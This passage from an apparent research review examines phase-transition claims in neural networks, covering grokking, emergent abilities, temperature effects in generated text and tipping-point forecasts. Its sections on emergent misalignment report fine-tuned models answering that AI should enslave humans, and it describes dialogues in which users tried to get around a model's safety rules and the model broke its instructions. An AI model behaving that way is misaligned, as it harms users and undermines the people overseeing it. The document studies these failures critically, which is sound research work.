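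This example also shows a weakness of linear response. Just before the transition, the neurons still fluctuate around Φ = 0, in a valley that remains stable. A susceptibility computed from those fluctuations would give little sign that another valley is about to become equally deep.

The theory explains one part of grokking, why a useful feature appears suddenly as noise, data or width changes, but not why this happens so late in a training run. It also leaves out the gap between training and test performance, because it replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues also applied the theory to addition modulo 401, where it predicts a mixed phase between σ² ≈ 0.227 and 0.175, with the error falling by about 30% across that range. These numbers come from solving the theory's equations, not from training networks.

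Bi and colleagues, whose finite-size tests of modular addition gave good evidence of a transition, also checked whether it was first-order. At their two largest primes, a statistic based on the order parameter's moments turned negative, which hints that it was. But near a first-order transition the trained copies should also fall into two groups, and the 50 copies formed only one. This doesn't rule out Rubin and colleagues' explanation, because in their mixed phase every large network contains both kinds of neuron in similar proportions, so the two groups would consist of neurons rather than networks. Measuring the overlaps of individual neurons would be a better test.

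Other researchers explain grokking as a slow process. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a proposal that grokking resembles the relaxation of glass. In this account, far more weight settings generalise than merely memorise, and training could reach the generalising ones early but takes a long time to find them. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) treats the overall size of the weights as the control parameter and measures how it affects the delay before grokking. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), an exponent for how bursts of gradient activity grow with network size rises gradually from 0.90 before grokking to 1.20 after it.

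These accounts are partly compatible, because a theory of equilibrium describes where a network should end up and a theory of relaxation describes how long that takes. Similarly, a cold magnet stays magnetized in its old direction for a while after the field reverses. Bi and colleagues argue that slow relaxation alone wouldn't explain why the curves for different primes cross near the same training fraction.

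### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in the most important solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

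The number of corners serves as the order parameter, and the control parameter is the number of training examples, n. The Bayesian posterior favours the solution with the lowest free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c,

where L is the loss, λ is the local learning coefficient and c is roughly constant. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. The hexagon fits better, with a loss of 0.0482, but its λ is 8.5. Going from 300 to 600 examples doubles the hexagon's advantage in loss and increases its penalty for complexity by only about 12%, so the hexagon eventually wins.

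The formula predicts that the hexagon takes over at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each value of n and found that it took over between 600 and 700. This is good agreement for a formula that is strictly valid only for very large n. Their program for recognising the polygons became unreliable below about 400 examples, so they advise against reading much into those results.

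They then trained the same network with SGD. In 400 runs, the loss tended to level off at values matching known polygon solutions, then drop to a lower one. The estimated local learning coefficient generally rose as the loss fell. But the change from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest transition in the posterior, never appeared in a training run.

A transition of the posterior and a jump in training are different events. The posterior for 500 examples puts most of its probability on pentagons, and the posterior for 800 puts most of it on hexagons, but no individual network has to change from one into the other. In a training run, the number of examples is fixed and a single network has to move between solutions in small steps, so it may never reach another solution that is far away or separated by a high barrier. Chen and colleagues propose that when a network jumps between two solutions in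 training, the posterior also has a transition between them, although a posterior transition need not produce a jump in training. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they observed and was inconclusive for two.

A data susceptibility describes the posterior, so it could correctly predict that more data favours a different solution even though the trained network stays at its current one.

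Training time is also an odd choice of control parameter. A physicist sets a magnet's temperature and lets the magnet settle before measuring it, but researchers measure a network in training while it is still changing. Even simple growth can look like a jump under these conditions. Suppose the strength x of some mechanism follows dx/dt = x(1 − x) and starts at one millionth. It takes 11.6 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 4.4 more to reach 0.9. A plot of x would show a long plateau followed by a sudden rise, although the equation has no transition.

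*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using an order parameter other than the metric being explained, in addition to the usual requirement that the change become sharper with size. If an internal measure changes before test accuracy does, the jump in accuracy is less likely to be an artifact of the test.

### Jumps created by the metric

For language models, the usual control parameter is model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from smaller models.

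Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right independently with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, its accuracy is p⁵. If the score is instead the number of wrong digits, its average is 5(1 − p).

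| Probability of each digit being right | Perfect answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

The middle column seems to show an ability appearing out of nowhere, while the last column shows steady progress by the same models.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden gains in ability depend on the choice of metric, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on long answers rose sharply with model size, but the number of edits needed to correct the same outputs fell smoothly. With a larger test set, even the smallest models scored above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities previously identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the right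 option gets the highest probability. The researchers could also produce apparently emergent abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

The objection is convincing for these cases, but it applies less to fragile decisions, because a choice really does flip when its margin crosses zero. It also suggests that flips may be predictable. If the margin changes smoothly with scale or training, one can track it and estimate when it will reach zero, even while the visible answer stays the same.

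### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports cases where the threshold remains even with a continuous metric. The study tested models at points throughout pretraining, using two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities. By both measures, performance stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. This is evidence of a real threshold, although a bend in a curve is weaker evidence than a jump. The same pattern would appear if a model had to learn the question format before it could use its knowledge.

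Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that jumps can also come from random variation between training runs. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds per model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. But most scaling curves use only one run per size, so they can show a sudden breakthrough when the next run happens to land in the successful group.

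The researchers ran a related experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights and continued training on different mixtures of news and MMLU questions, repeating the training 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the right format. With 10%, some copies still scored near zero and others reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around that level or higher. The two groups at 10% were also distinct in loss (p < 0.001), so the split wasn't caused by accuracy being a coarse metric.

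One would expect two groups of outcomes at the same setting near a first-order transition. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the success rate changes more sharply in a larger system, and they describe the change as gradual for most of the range. Moving from 5% to 10% MMLU data changes the average score mainly by moving some runs into the other group, so the average response to data describes hardly any individual model.

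Abrupt change is not universal, either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes an analysis of twelve benchmarks, none of which showed the sharp transition described in Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence.

Internal measures also help answer the metric objection, since they don't depend on how anyone grades an answer. The induction circuit, for example, forms during a limited period of training. Arnold and colleagues searched for such periods automatically in the Pythia models. For each point in training, they calculated how easily an ideal classifier could tell text generated just before that point from text generated just after it. Some peaks in this quantity appeared for many prompts and coincided with rapid changes in the distribution of the weights. Other peaks occurred at different times for different prompts, so a model may learn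 different behaviours quickly at different stages.

The method doesn't require a human to choose an order parameter, but it can detect trivial changes. When Arnold and colleagues gave the Pythia models a bare number as the prompt, the output changed abruptly between the prompts 2020 and 2021, probably because the models' vocabulary represents numbers in that range as one token up to 2020 and as two tokens after it. Researchers can therefore answer the objection about metrics by showing rapid internal change, but they still have to find out what changed.

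### Emergent misalignment

A model can start misbehaving broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of harmless questions about other subjects, while the original model gave none. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it.

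Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the change from aligned to misaligned behaviour happened suddenly, and that the weights also changed suddenly. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. At rank 1, its smallest form, the addition to a layer's output is b(a·x), where x is the layer's input and a and b are trained vectors. Fine-tuning therefore learns only a direction, b, and a rule for how strongly to add it. They found that b rotated sharply during training, along with the change in behaviour.

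Such a rotation would be a useful order parameter because it is internal to the model and easy to measure. Developers could also use it during fine-tuning to detect a change in behaviour before anyone had tested the model's answers, but only if the rotation recurs in other runs and reliably coincides with that change.

#### Repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the transition and then reverse it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. They also ran the cycle in the opposite order. Each phase lasted about 700 steps. One set of runs used a single rank-1 adapter, as in Turner and colleagues' setup, and another used rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

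To detect a rotation, they compared the learned vector at each step with its values five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine between the displacements from the current vector to those two values is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed. To measure behaviour, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model score the answers.

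The first round of fine-tuning on risky advice produced misalignment, as expected. Only 40 safe examples then removed most of it, and the model stayed aligned when it was fine-tuned on the risky advice again. This looked like strong hysteresis, since the same data had a large effect on a fresh model and almost none on one already trained on the risky advice and then the safe examples.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Longer answers give the model more tokens to learn from per example, which might explain part of the effect, although the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. Like the preference-tuning experiment in which one path had twice as many training steps, this experiment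 shows that an uncontrolled difference between two stages of training can easily look like hysteresis.

The rotation was not a reliable signal. In the single-adapter run, the cosine spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but in the later phases it only fluctuated irregularly, in ways that did not match the changes in behaviour. Rao and colleagues conclude that no reproducible transition in the weights predicted misalignment.

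Rao and colleagues' evidence against the original finding is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Only the first phase resembles Turner and colleagues' experiment, because it starts with an untrained adapter. A spike did occur in that phase. Rao and colleagues say it didn't correspond to the rise in misalignment, but the misalignment curve they cite comes from the runs with larger adapters. Settling the matter would require comparing the spike with the behaviour of the same model. The rapid realignment took only about five steps, which is too fast for a measure that compares each position with those five steps before and after it.

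Turner and colleagues found evidence that a rotation and a behavioural change can occur together when a small adapter learns from scratch. Rao and colleagues found evidence that this rotation is not a general marker of misalignment, since behaviour can change later without a recognisable spike. Their strongest finding, the effect of answer length, doesn't depend on the disputed comparison. Neither group tested whether the change becomes sharper as system size increases.

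#### Evidence for gradual change

The behavioural measure may exaggerate any jump, which is Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applied to misalignment. Rao and colleagues, following Turner and colleagues, count an answer as misaligned if it is coherent and its alignment score is below 30 out of 100. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, and their average falls steadily from 75 to 60, 45 and 30. The share below 30 then rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16% and 50%.

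Betley and colleagues used a finer measure, the log-probability of misaligned choices. They tracked it every ten steps while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure or insecure code, with five random seeds. The two kinds of run began to diverge after about 40 steps, with the log-probability rising steadily for insecure code and levelling off or falling for secure code. The bold curves in their plot are averages over seeds, which could smooth out jumps that happen at different times, but the results show no evidence of a sudden switch.

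Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with the loss on the fine-tuning data in Qwen and Phi-4 models. In most cases, misalignment grew roughly logarithmically as the loss fell. They also varied the learning-rate schedule while training on risky financial advice, looking for two runs that fitted the advice equally well but differed in alignment. The largest difference they found kept shrinking as they added evaluation questions, so it was probably noise. If separate aligned and misaligned solutions existed at the same loss, as in a system with two stable states, this search might have found them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the runs could still have reached different solutions that all cause misalignment.

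It is also unclear whether one order parameter would work for every dataset. Earlier researchers had proposed that different kinds of harmful data push models along a shared misalignment direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested this on Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct by taking the direction from a copy trained on insecure code and removing it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, while removing the direction found in the medical copy reduced it. The same study lowered misalignment significantly by changing the training data from an advice format to a coding format, or the reverse, without altering the content. A measurement along one direction could therefore track misalignment in one fine-tuning run but give misleading results in another.

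### Entropy autocorrelation as a possible warning

A system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it approaches a transition, so each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. This similarity, measured by the lag-1 autocorrelation, can warn of the transition, and researchers in other fields use it that way. In the cubic model with one stable state, no push and weak noise, the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart is about e^(−|r|). It rises from 0.37 at r = −1 to 0.90 at r = −0.1 and 0.99 at r = −0.01.

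*What do Uncertainty Lens tell about Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) measures the entropy of successive next-token distributions, which is high where the model is unsure what comes next. Models with emergent misalignment were more uncertain than the originals, but so was a control model fine-tuned on harmless data. A raised lag-1 autocorrelation distinguished the misaligned models, meaning that their high-entropy tokens tended to follow other high-entropy tokens. The researchers interpret this as uncertainty about whether to behave well or badly, rather than about wording.

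This is evidence of a difference between models after fine-tuning, but not of an early warning, because the autocorrelation is measured along the tokens of a response and the change to be predicted happens over training steps. One could test for an early warning by fine-tuning a model on harmful data, measuring the autocorrelation at every checkpoint, and checking whether it rises before misaligned answers become common. Control runs on harmless data would show how often it gives a false alarm.

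The test would also have to exclude simpler explanations. For example, suppose half of a model's responses have an average entropy of 1 and the other half an average of 2, and token entropies vary independently around each response's average with a variance of 0.25. The autocorrelation across all the pooled tokens is then 0.5, even though successive tokens within a response are uncorrelated. A model that gives two very different kinds of answer could therefore produce a high value.

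Even a well-designed warning of this type would miss some transitions. Autocorrelation rises when the current state loses stability. In Rubin and colleagues' network, the state at Φ = 0 is still stable when the other valleys become equally deep, so the neurons would not necessarily slow down before the transition. A warning based on recovery time can work only if the aligned state becomes less stable before the model leaves it, and no experiment has yet shown this for emergent misalignment.

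## Observations of generated text and long conversations

Some researchers treat text generated by a language model as the physical system. Tokens take the place of spins, and the usual control parameter is the sampling temperature. This approach requires thousands of texts at each setting, but no access to the model's weights or activations.

### Sampling temperature

Sampling divides the logits by the temperature T at each token. At T = 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned in training. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) stress that T controls the probability of each token given the tokens before it, whereas physical temperature controls the probabilities of whole configurations.

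Lowering a Boltzmann temperature and lowering the sampling temperature can have opposite effects on the most likely text. Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens, starting with A 60% of the time and B 40%. After A it has ten equally likely second tokens, and after B only one. The text that starts with B is the most likely, at 40%, and each of the others has a probability of 6%. Halving a Boltzmann temperature squares the probability of every text and rescales, which raises the B text to 82%. Halving the sampling temperature instead squares the probabilities at each token and rescales them there, so the model starts with A more often and the B text falls to 31%.

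Let the energy of a text be minus the logarithm of its probability at T = 1. The heat capacity is the rate at which average energy rises with temperature. In equilibrium, it equals the variance of the energy divided by T², so it can't be negative. In the example, however, halving the sampling temperature raises the average energy from 2.05 to 2.23, which implies a negative heat capacity. Arnold and colleagues found the same effect in Pythia-70M at some low temperatures.

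A form of the fluctuation–dissipation identity still holds. With β = 1/T, the average of any observable φ of the text changes at the rate

d⟨φ⟩/dβ = Cov(φ, Σ(zₜ − ⟨zₜ⟩)).

The sum runs over all positions t in the text, zₜ is the logit of the chosen token, and ⟨zₜ⟩ is the average logit under the model's probabilities at that position. Texts sampled at a single temperature are therefore enough to calculate the response to a small change in temperature. Because the covariance is with this sum rather than with the text's total energy, formulas from equilibrium physics can give the wrong answer.

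For a fixed context, changing the temperature T never changes which token is most likely. With a logit margin of 2, the most likely token is 17 times as likely as its rival at T = 0.7 and 4 times as likely at T = 1.4. Temperature experiments can show how often a model departs from its most likely token, but they don't show what would make a different token most likely.

### Finding abrupt changes without an order parameter

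To locate abrupt changes without an order parameter, Arnold and colleagues pool the outputs from a few settings on each side of a candidate point and calculate the distance between the two pools. Their main distance can be written as

D = ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of text x on the two sides. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. If the probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" rises from 10% to 90%, D is 0.64. If it rises from 40% to 60%, D is only 0.04. For very small steps, D is proportional to the Fisher information with respect to the setting.

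The experiments varied a number in the prompt, the sampling temperature and the amount of training. In one test, the prompt asked whether a number was larger than 42. D had a clear peak around 42 for two models tuned to follow instructions or chat, but stayed flat for the base models, which had no such tuning. The method therefore found a real decision boundary from the outputs alone. Any logistic choice between two answers produces such a peak, so the peak isn't evidence of a phase transition.

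When Pythia-70M continued a sentence by ten tokens, D peaked at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. The peaks separate three regions that Arnold and colleagues call frozen, coherent and disordered. The results depended strongly on the prompt. The lower peak may come from a close choice between two tokens. For a two-token choice, the Fisher information with respect to T is largest when T is about a quarter of the gap between their logits. A peak at 0.02 would fit a gap of about 0.08, which makes the favoured token only 1.09 times as likely as the other at T = 1. If so, the peak reflects a fragile decision, which one could check by reading the logits at each position.

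Arnold and colleagues suggest that the change near 0.5 is better described as a crossover than a phase transition. They saw a similar change in a simple model that draws words according to their overall frequency, with no interaction between words. They also found that some of the sharpest peaks during training came from single checkpoints where the output changed severely and then returned almost to what it had been, so these peaks did not separate two lasting phases.

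### Correlations in longer texts

Text length is a natural measure of system size because a longer text is more of the same system. Nakaishi and colleagues generated 10,000 texts at each of a range of lengths and temperatures with Pythia-160M. They labelled each word with its part of speech and calculated

τ = N × (variance of the share of proper nouns between texts),

where N is the number of labels. This is like the variance of a magnet's magnetization divided by the number of spins. If distant words are nearly independent, the variance falls as 1/N and τ levels off in longer texts.

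Above a temperature of about 1, τ levelled off as N increased. Below it, τ kept growing in proportion to N, and the texts tended to fall into repeated phrases. At T = 1, the correlation between words fell as a power of the distance between them, as it does at a magnet's critical point. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters behaved similarly, as did models trained on five other languages. This is the best evidence so far of a phase transition in generated text, because the behaviour changes with system size in the expected way.

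*Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026) points out that a single random bit shared by the whole system can also produce growth in proportion to N. Suppose proper nouns make up 30% of half the texts and 10% of the other half. The variance of this proportion between texts stays at about 0.01 however long they are, so τ grows as 0.01N. Nakaishi and colleagues prompted the model with only a start marker, so the subject could vary from text to text. The change near T = 1 might occur where the model stops keeping to a subject. Starting every text from the same long prompt would remove much of this variation.

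*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which language-model agents occupied the sites of a grid. For one of three models, the susceptibility peak grew in proportion to the number of agents. The study attributes this growth to a bias that weakened as the temperature rose, rather than to a critical point.

Power laws are even weaker evidence of a critical point. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, studied an artificial grammar in which one symbol produces two, each of those produces two more, and so on until the text has 1,024 tokens. They calculated the exact next-token probabilities, so training errors could not affect the results. The dependence between tokens fell roughly as a power of distance at every temperature they tested, with no sign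 of a critical point.

A simplified version with only two symbols explains this. The path between two tokens runs up the tree to their common ancestor and back down, and each step multiplies the correlation by a constant q. Doubling the distance between the tokens adds about two steps, so it always multiplies the correlation by q². The correlation therefore decays as a power law for any q between 0 and 1.

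Mikhaylovskiy (2025) reports in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* that text is periodic at low temperatures and amorphous at high ones, with power-law correlations over distances of up to 2,000 words at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. The power law alone doesn't show that the text is critical. The grammar doesn't fully explain Nakaishi and colleagues' results, though, because correlations in their texts at T = 0.4 settled at a positive value at long distances and those in the grammar did not.

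### Token embeddings as spins

In *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a text as a chain of spins, with each token's embedding as one spin. They generated 1,000 texts of about 300 tokens at each temperature, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their susceptibility measures how much the sum of a text's embeddings varies between texts, divided by the text's length. It peaked near T = 1.4 in all the models, and the average embedding changed quickly around the same temperature.

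The experiments did not show the size scaling that a phase transition requires. When the length increased from 100 to 300 tokens, the signal reportedly converged, whereas a peak at a true critical point should keep growing. Larger models had higher peaks, but their embeddings also have more dimensions, and the curves for different models did not collapse onto one another. Ruan and colleagues fitted power laws on both sides of the peak and found an exponent of about 0.1. With that exponent, getting ten times closer to the critical temperature raises the susceptibility by only 26%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary smooth peak.

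The peak comes from an average over every position in 1,000 texts, so it can't identify a particular decision, such as a token at which two answers were nearly tied. It also doesn't measure the response to a perturbation, because the equilibrium identity that links variance to response doesn't hold for sampled text.

An earlier paper, *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025), draws a stronger conclusion from a similar quantity. It compares a transformer to the O(N) model, which replaces the Ising model's up-or-down spins with vectors of N components. It defines a text's energy as the sum of the dot products between all pairs of its token embeddings, divided by the text's length. In Qwen2.5 models, the energy changed sharply near T = 1.2. At higher temperatures, it fell again in models with up to 3 billion parameters but not in those with 7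 billion or more. Sun and Haghighat interpret this to mean that at about 7 billion parameters, models gain the ability to recognise when they are producing nonsense.

The energy can't show this. The sum over all pairs is the squared length of the summed embeddings, apart from a minus sign that the reported negative values seem to require. Shuffling the words of a text leaves that sum unchanged, so a sensible sentence and its scrambled version have the same energy. At very high temperatures, the model picks tokens almost uniformly, and the energy depends mainly on the average embedding in its vocabulary. According to Qwen's published specifications, the Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters use the same table to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, while the larger ones use two separate tables. The change from one table to two falls exactly at the supposed threshold and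 could explain it.

Evidence from later small models doesn't support a fixed threshold either. When the Qwen team released Qwen3 in 2025, it said the 4-billion-parameter version could rival the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter model. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, the smallest Qwen3 model also had the same kind of susceptibility peak as the largest.

| Study | Models | What changes | Temperature |
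|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Pythia-70M | distribution of ten-token texts | 0.02 and 0.5 |
| Mikhaylovskiy | several | correlations between words | 0.7 to 1 |
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Pythia, 160M to 2.8B | growth of correlations with length | about 1 |
| Sun and Haghighat | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | energy of embeddings | about 1.2 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | variance of summed embeddings | about 1.4 |

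At a true transition in a very large system, different observables normally change at the same temperature. The models in this table differ too much for us to tell whether that happens here. A simple check would be to calculate all of these quantities on the same texts.

### A tipping-point formula for one attention head

Johnson and Huo make a more specific prediction, the number of good outputs a model will produce before it switches to bad ones. Their *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025) starts with a single attention head. The head averages the vectors of all the tokens so far, weighting each vector by the exponential of its dot product with the latest token's vector. The next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with this average.

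Let A be the prompt's vector, B the vector of a good token and D the vector of a bad one. After n copies of B, the head favours D if

n e^(B·B) (B·D − B·B) > e^(A·B) (A·B − A·D).

The left side is the pull towards D from the copies of B, and the right side is the prompt's pull towards B. Solving for n gives the tipping point:

n* = e^(A·B) (A·B − A·D) / [e^(B·B) (B·D − B·B)],

rounded up. In Johnson and Huo's main example, A·B = 0.314, A·D = 0.171, B·B = 0.672 and B·D = 0.710. The formula gives 2.65, so the head produces B three times and then switches to D. Apart from a positive factor, the margin in favour of B is 0.122 after one copy, 0.048 after two and −0.026 after three.

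The formula is exact for this head, but the head has no learned weight matrices, no information about token positions and no MLP, and it always picks the top token. A delayed switch also requires B·D to be larger than B·B, where B is the good token's vector and D is the bad token's. This is impossible if all the vectors have the same length. In the example, D has a length of 1.00 and B a length of 0.82.

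Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, tested a related spin model in GPT-2. They used the output of each of its 144 heads to predict the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer on 20 factual prompts. The strongest correlation between a head's predictions and the model's actual logit differences was −0.70, so that head's predictions tended to fall as the actual differences rose. If the heads were independent and unrelated to the answers, at least one of the 144 would still show a correlation this strong about one time in ten.

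Removing this head on one prompt moved the logit difference only from −0.85 to −0.88, while removing a control head moved it to −1.72. These results give the spin model little support, and they don't test the tipping-point formula.

### Forecasting harmful output

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) extends the formula to whole models. "Fusion-fission" refers to token vectors gathering into clusters and separating again as they pass through the layers. B is now the average activation over six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average over six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". C is the average activation over the conversation so far.

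If C·D is larger than C·B, the forecast is that undesirable output comes immediately. Otherwise it comes after about

n* = [C·(B − D) / B·(D − B)] exp(B·(C − B))

sentences or phrases, or never if B·(D − B) is negative.

In their main test, Johnson and Huo used seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. The prompts asked whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The forecast of immediate or delayed undesirable output was right in 19 of 21 cases (90%). They compare this with a 50% baseline, which gives p = 0.0001.

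A coin toss is a weak baseline. If 17 of the 21 cases belonged to the same class, always guessing that class would be right 81% of the time, and a method with that accuracy would get at least 19 right about one time in five. The cases are also not independent, since they are three prompts repeated across related models.

The test barely depends on the formula, because the choice between immediate and delayed depends only on the sign of C·(D − B). Johnson and Huo also let the model generate one token before they make the forecast, so it already contains a little of the answer. The 90% result therefore doesn't show that n* is accurate. They did test the timing in simulations of a single transformer block with toy vectors and 50 sets of random weights. The switch came at step 5.1 on average, compared with step 4 for the simple head. That is fairly close, but a trained model could behave differently.

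The sign of C·(D − B) could also be uninformative, because activations from unrelated prompts often have a large component in common. If that component contributes +50 to C·(D − B) and the prompt's content contributes between −5 and +5, the forecast is "immediate" for every prompt. Johnson and Huo use raw activations, so repeating the test after subtracting the average activation would be a useful control.

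They also made predictions about long conversations in April 2025, eleven months before Stanford researchers released chat logs that could test them. The logs contained 207,443 usable chatbot turns from 19 people who reported psychological harm. A chatbot turn was more likely to be harmful if more of the earlier conversation had been harmful (odds ratio 4.7) or if the user's last message was harmful (odds ratio 2.7). The conversation's length made no significant difference.

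These predictions were correct, and publishing them in advance makes them more credible. But the analysis used labels attached to the messages rather than activation vectors, so it did not test the proposed mechanism. If some conversations are more harmful than others throughout, earlier turns will predict later ones whatever the cause.

A full test would need several hundred prompts, including many that lead to each outcome, with the phrases for B and D fixed in advance. It should compare n* with the number of desirable sentences the model produces. The formula would also have to outperform three baselines: always guessing the more common class, using the model's logit margin at the first token, and training a classifier on the same activations.

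### Broken instructions in long dialogues

One exploratory experiment looked for sudden change during a conversation. It used 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and recorded activations every five turns from turn 5 to turn 30. In 14 dialogues the model had to avoid contractions such as "don't", and in the other 12 the user tried to get around its safety rules. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, including all 12 about safety. The change was abrupt in 20 of the 21, most often around turn 10.

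Violations like these can look abrupt even if nothing in the model changes suddenly, because a single contraction breaks the rule. If the model had a constant 7% chance of using a contraction at each turn, about half the dialogues would contain a violation by turn 10. Measuring the probability of a contraction at every turn would show whether it jumps or rises gradually. Variance did not increase before the violations, so the experiment provides no evidence of the fluctuations that often precede a continuous transition.

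Activations at two of the 80 layers predicted with 85.7% accuracy which dialogues would end in a violation. At turn 5, the accuracy was 71.4%. These figures match 12 and 10 correct predictions across the 14 contraction dialogues. Always predicting a violation would have been right for 9, so the turn 5 prediction was right for only one more dialogue.

### The proposal that language models are near a critical point

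Neuroscientists have suggested that brains operate near a critical point, where small inputs can have large and far-reaching effects, and some AI researchers have proposed the same about language models. The results from Nakaishi and colleagues offer some support, since correlations change their behaviour near T = 1 and the model also predicts human text best at that temperature. The prediction result isn't surprising, because training adjusts the model's predictions at T = 1. It is more interesting that the correlations change at nearly the same temperature. Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that natural language itself is critical.

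Being near a critical point might also help a model learn. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond*, report that an 8-billion-parameter model tuned to a critical point in training solved unfamiliar physics problems much better than far larger models. To show that criticality was the cause, one would have to compare this model with checkpoints chosen by ordinary methods, such as their scores on held-out problems.

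If the proposal is right, correlations between a model's internal representations should extend further in deeper models, and bursts of large activations should follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.5 just before a new ability appears. The power law alone would be weak evidence, because power laws can arise without a critical point.

The most useful prediction is that fine-tuning a model during a critical period of training should take 10 to 100 times less feedback to reach a given alignment score than fine-tuning the same model after training has settled. Testing this comes close to measuring a susceptibility, since it compares the response to the same push at two points in training. Researchers would have to identify the critical period beforehand, using a separate measurement such as the distance between output distributions. Otherwise they could call any period of fast learning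 critical after the fact.
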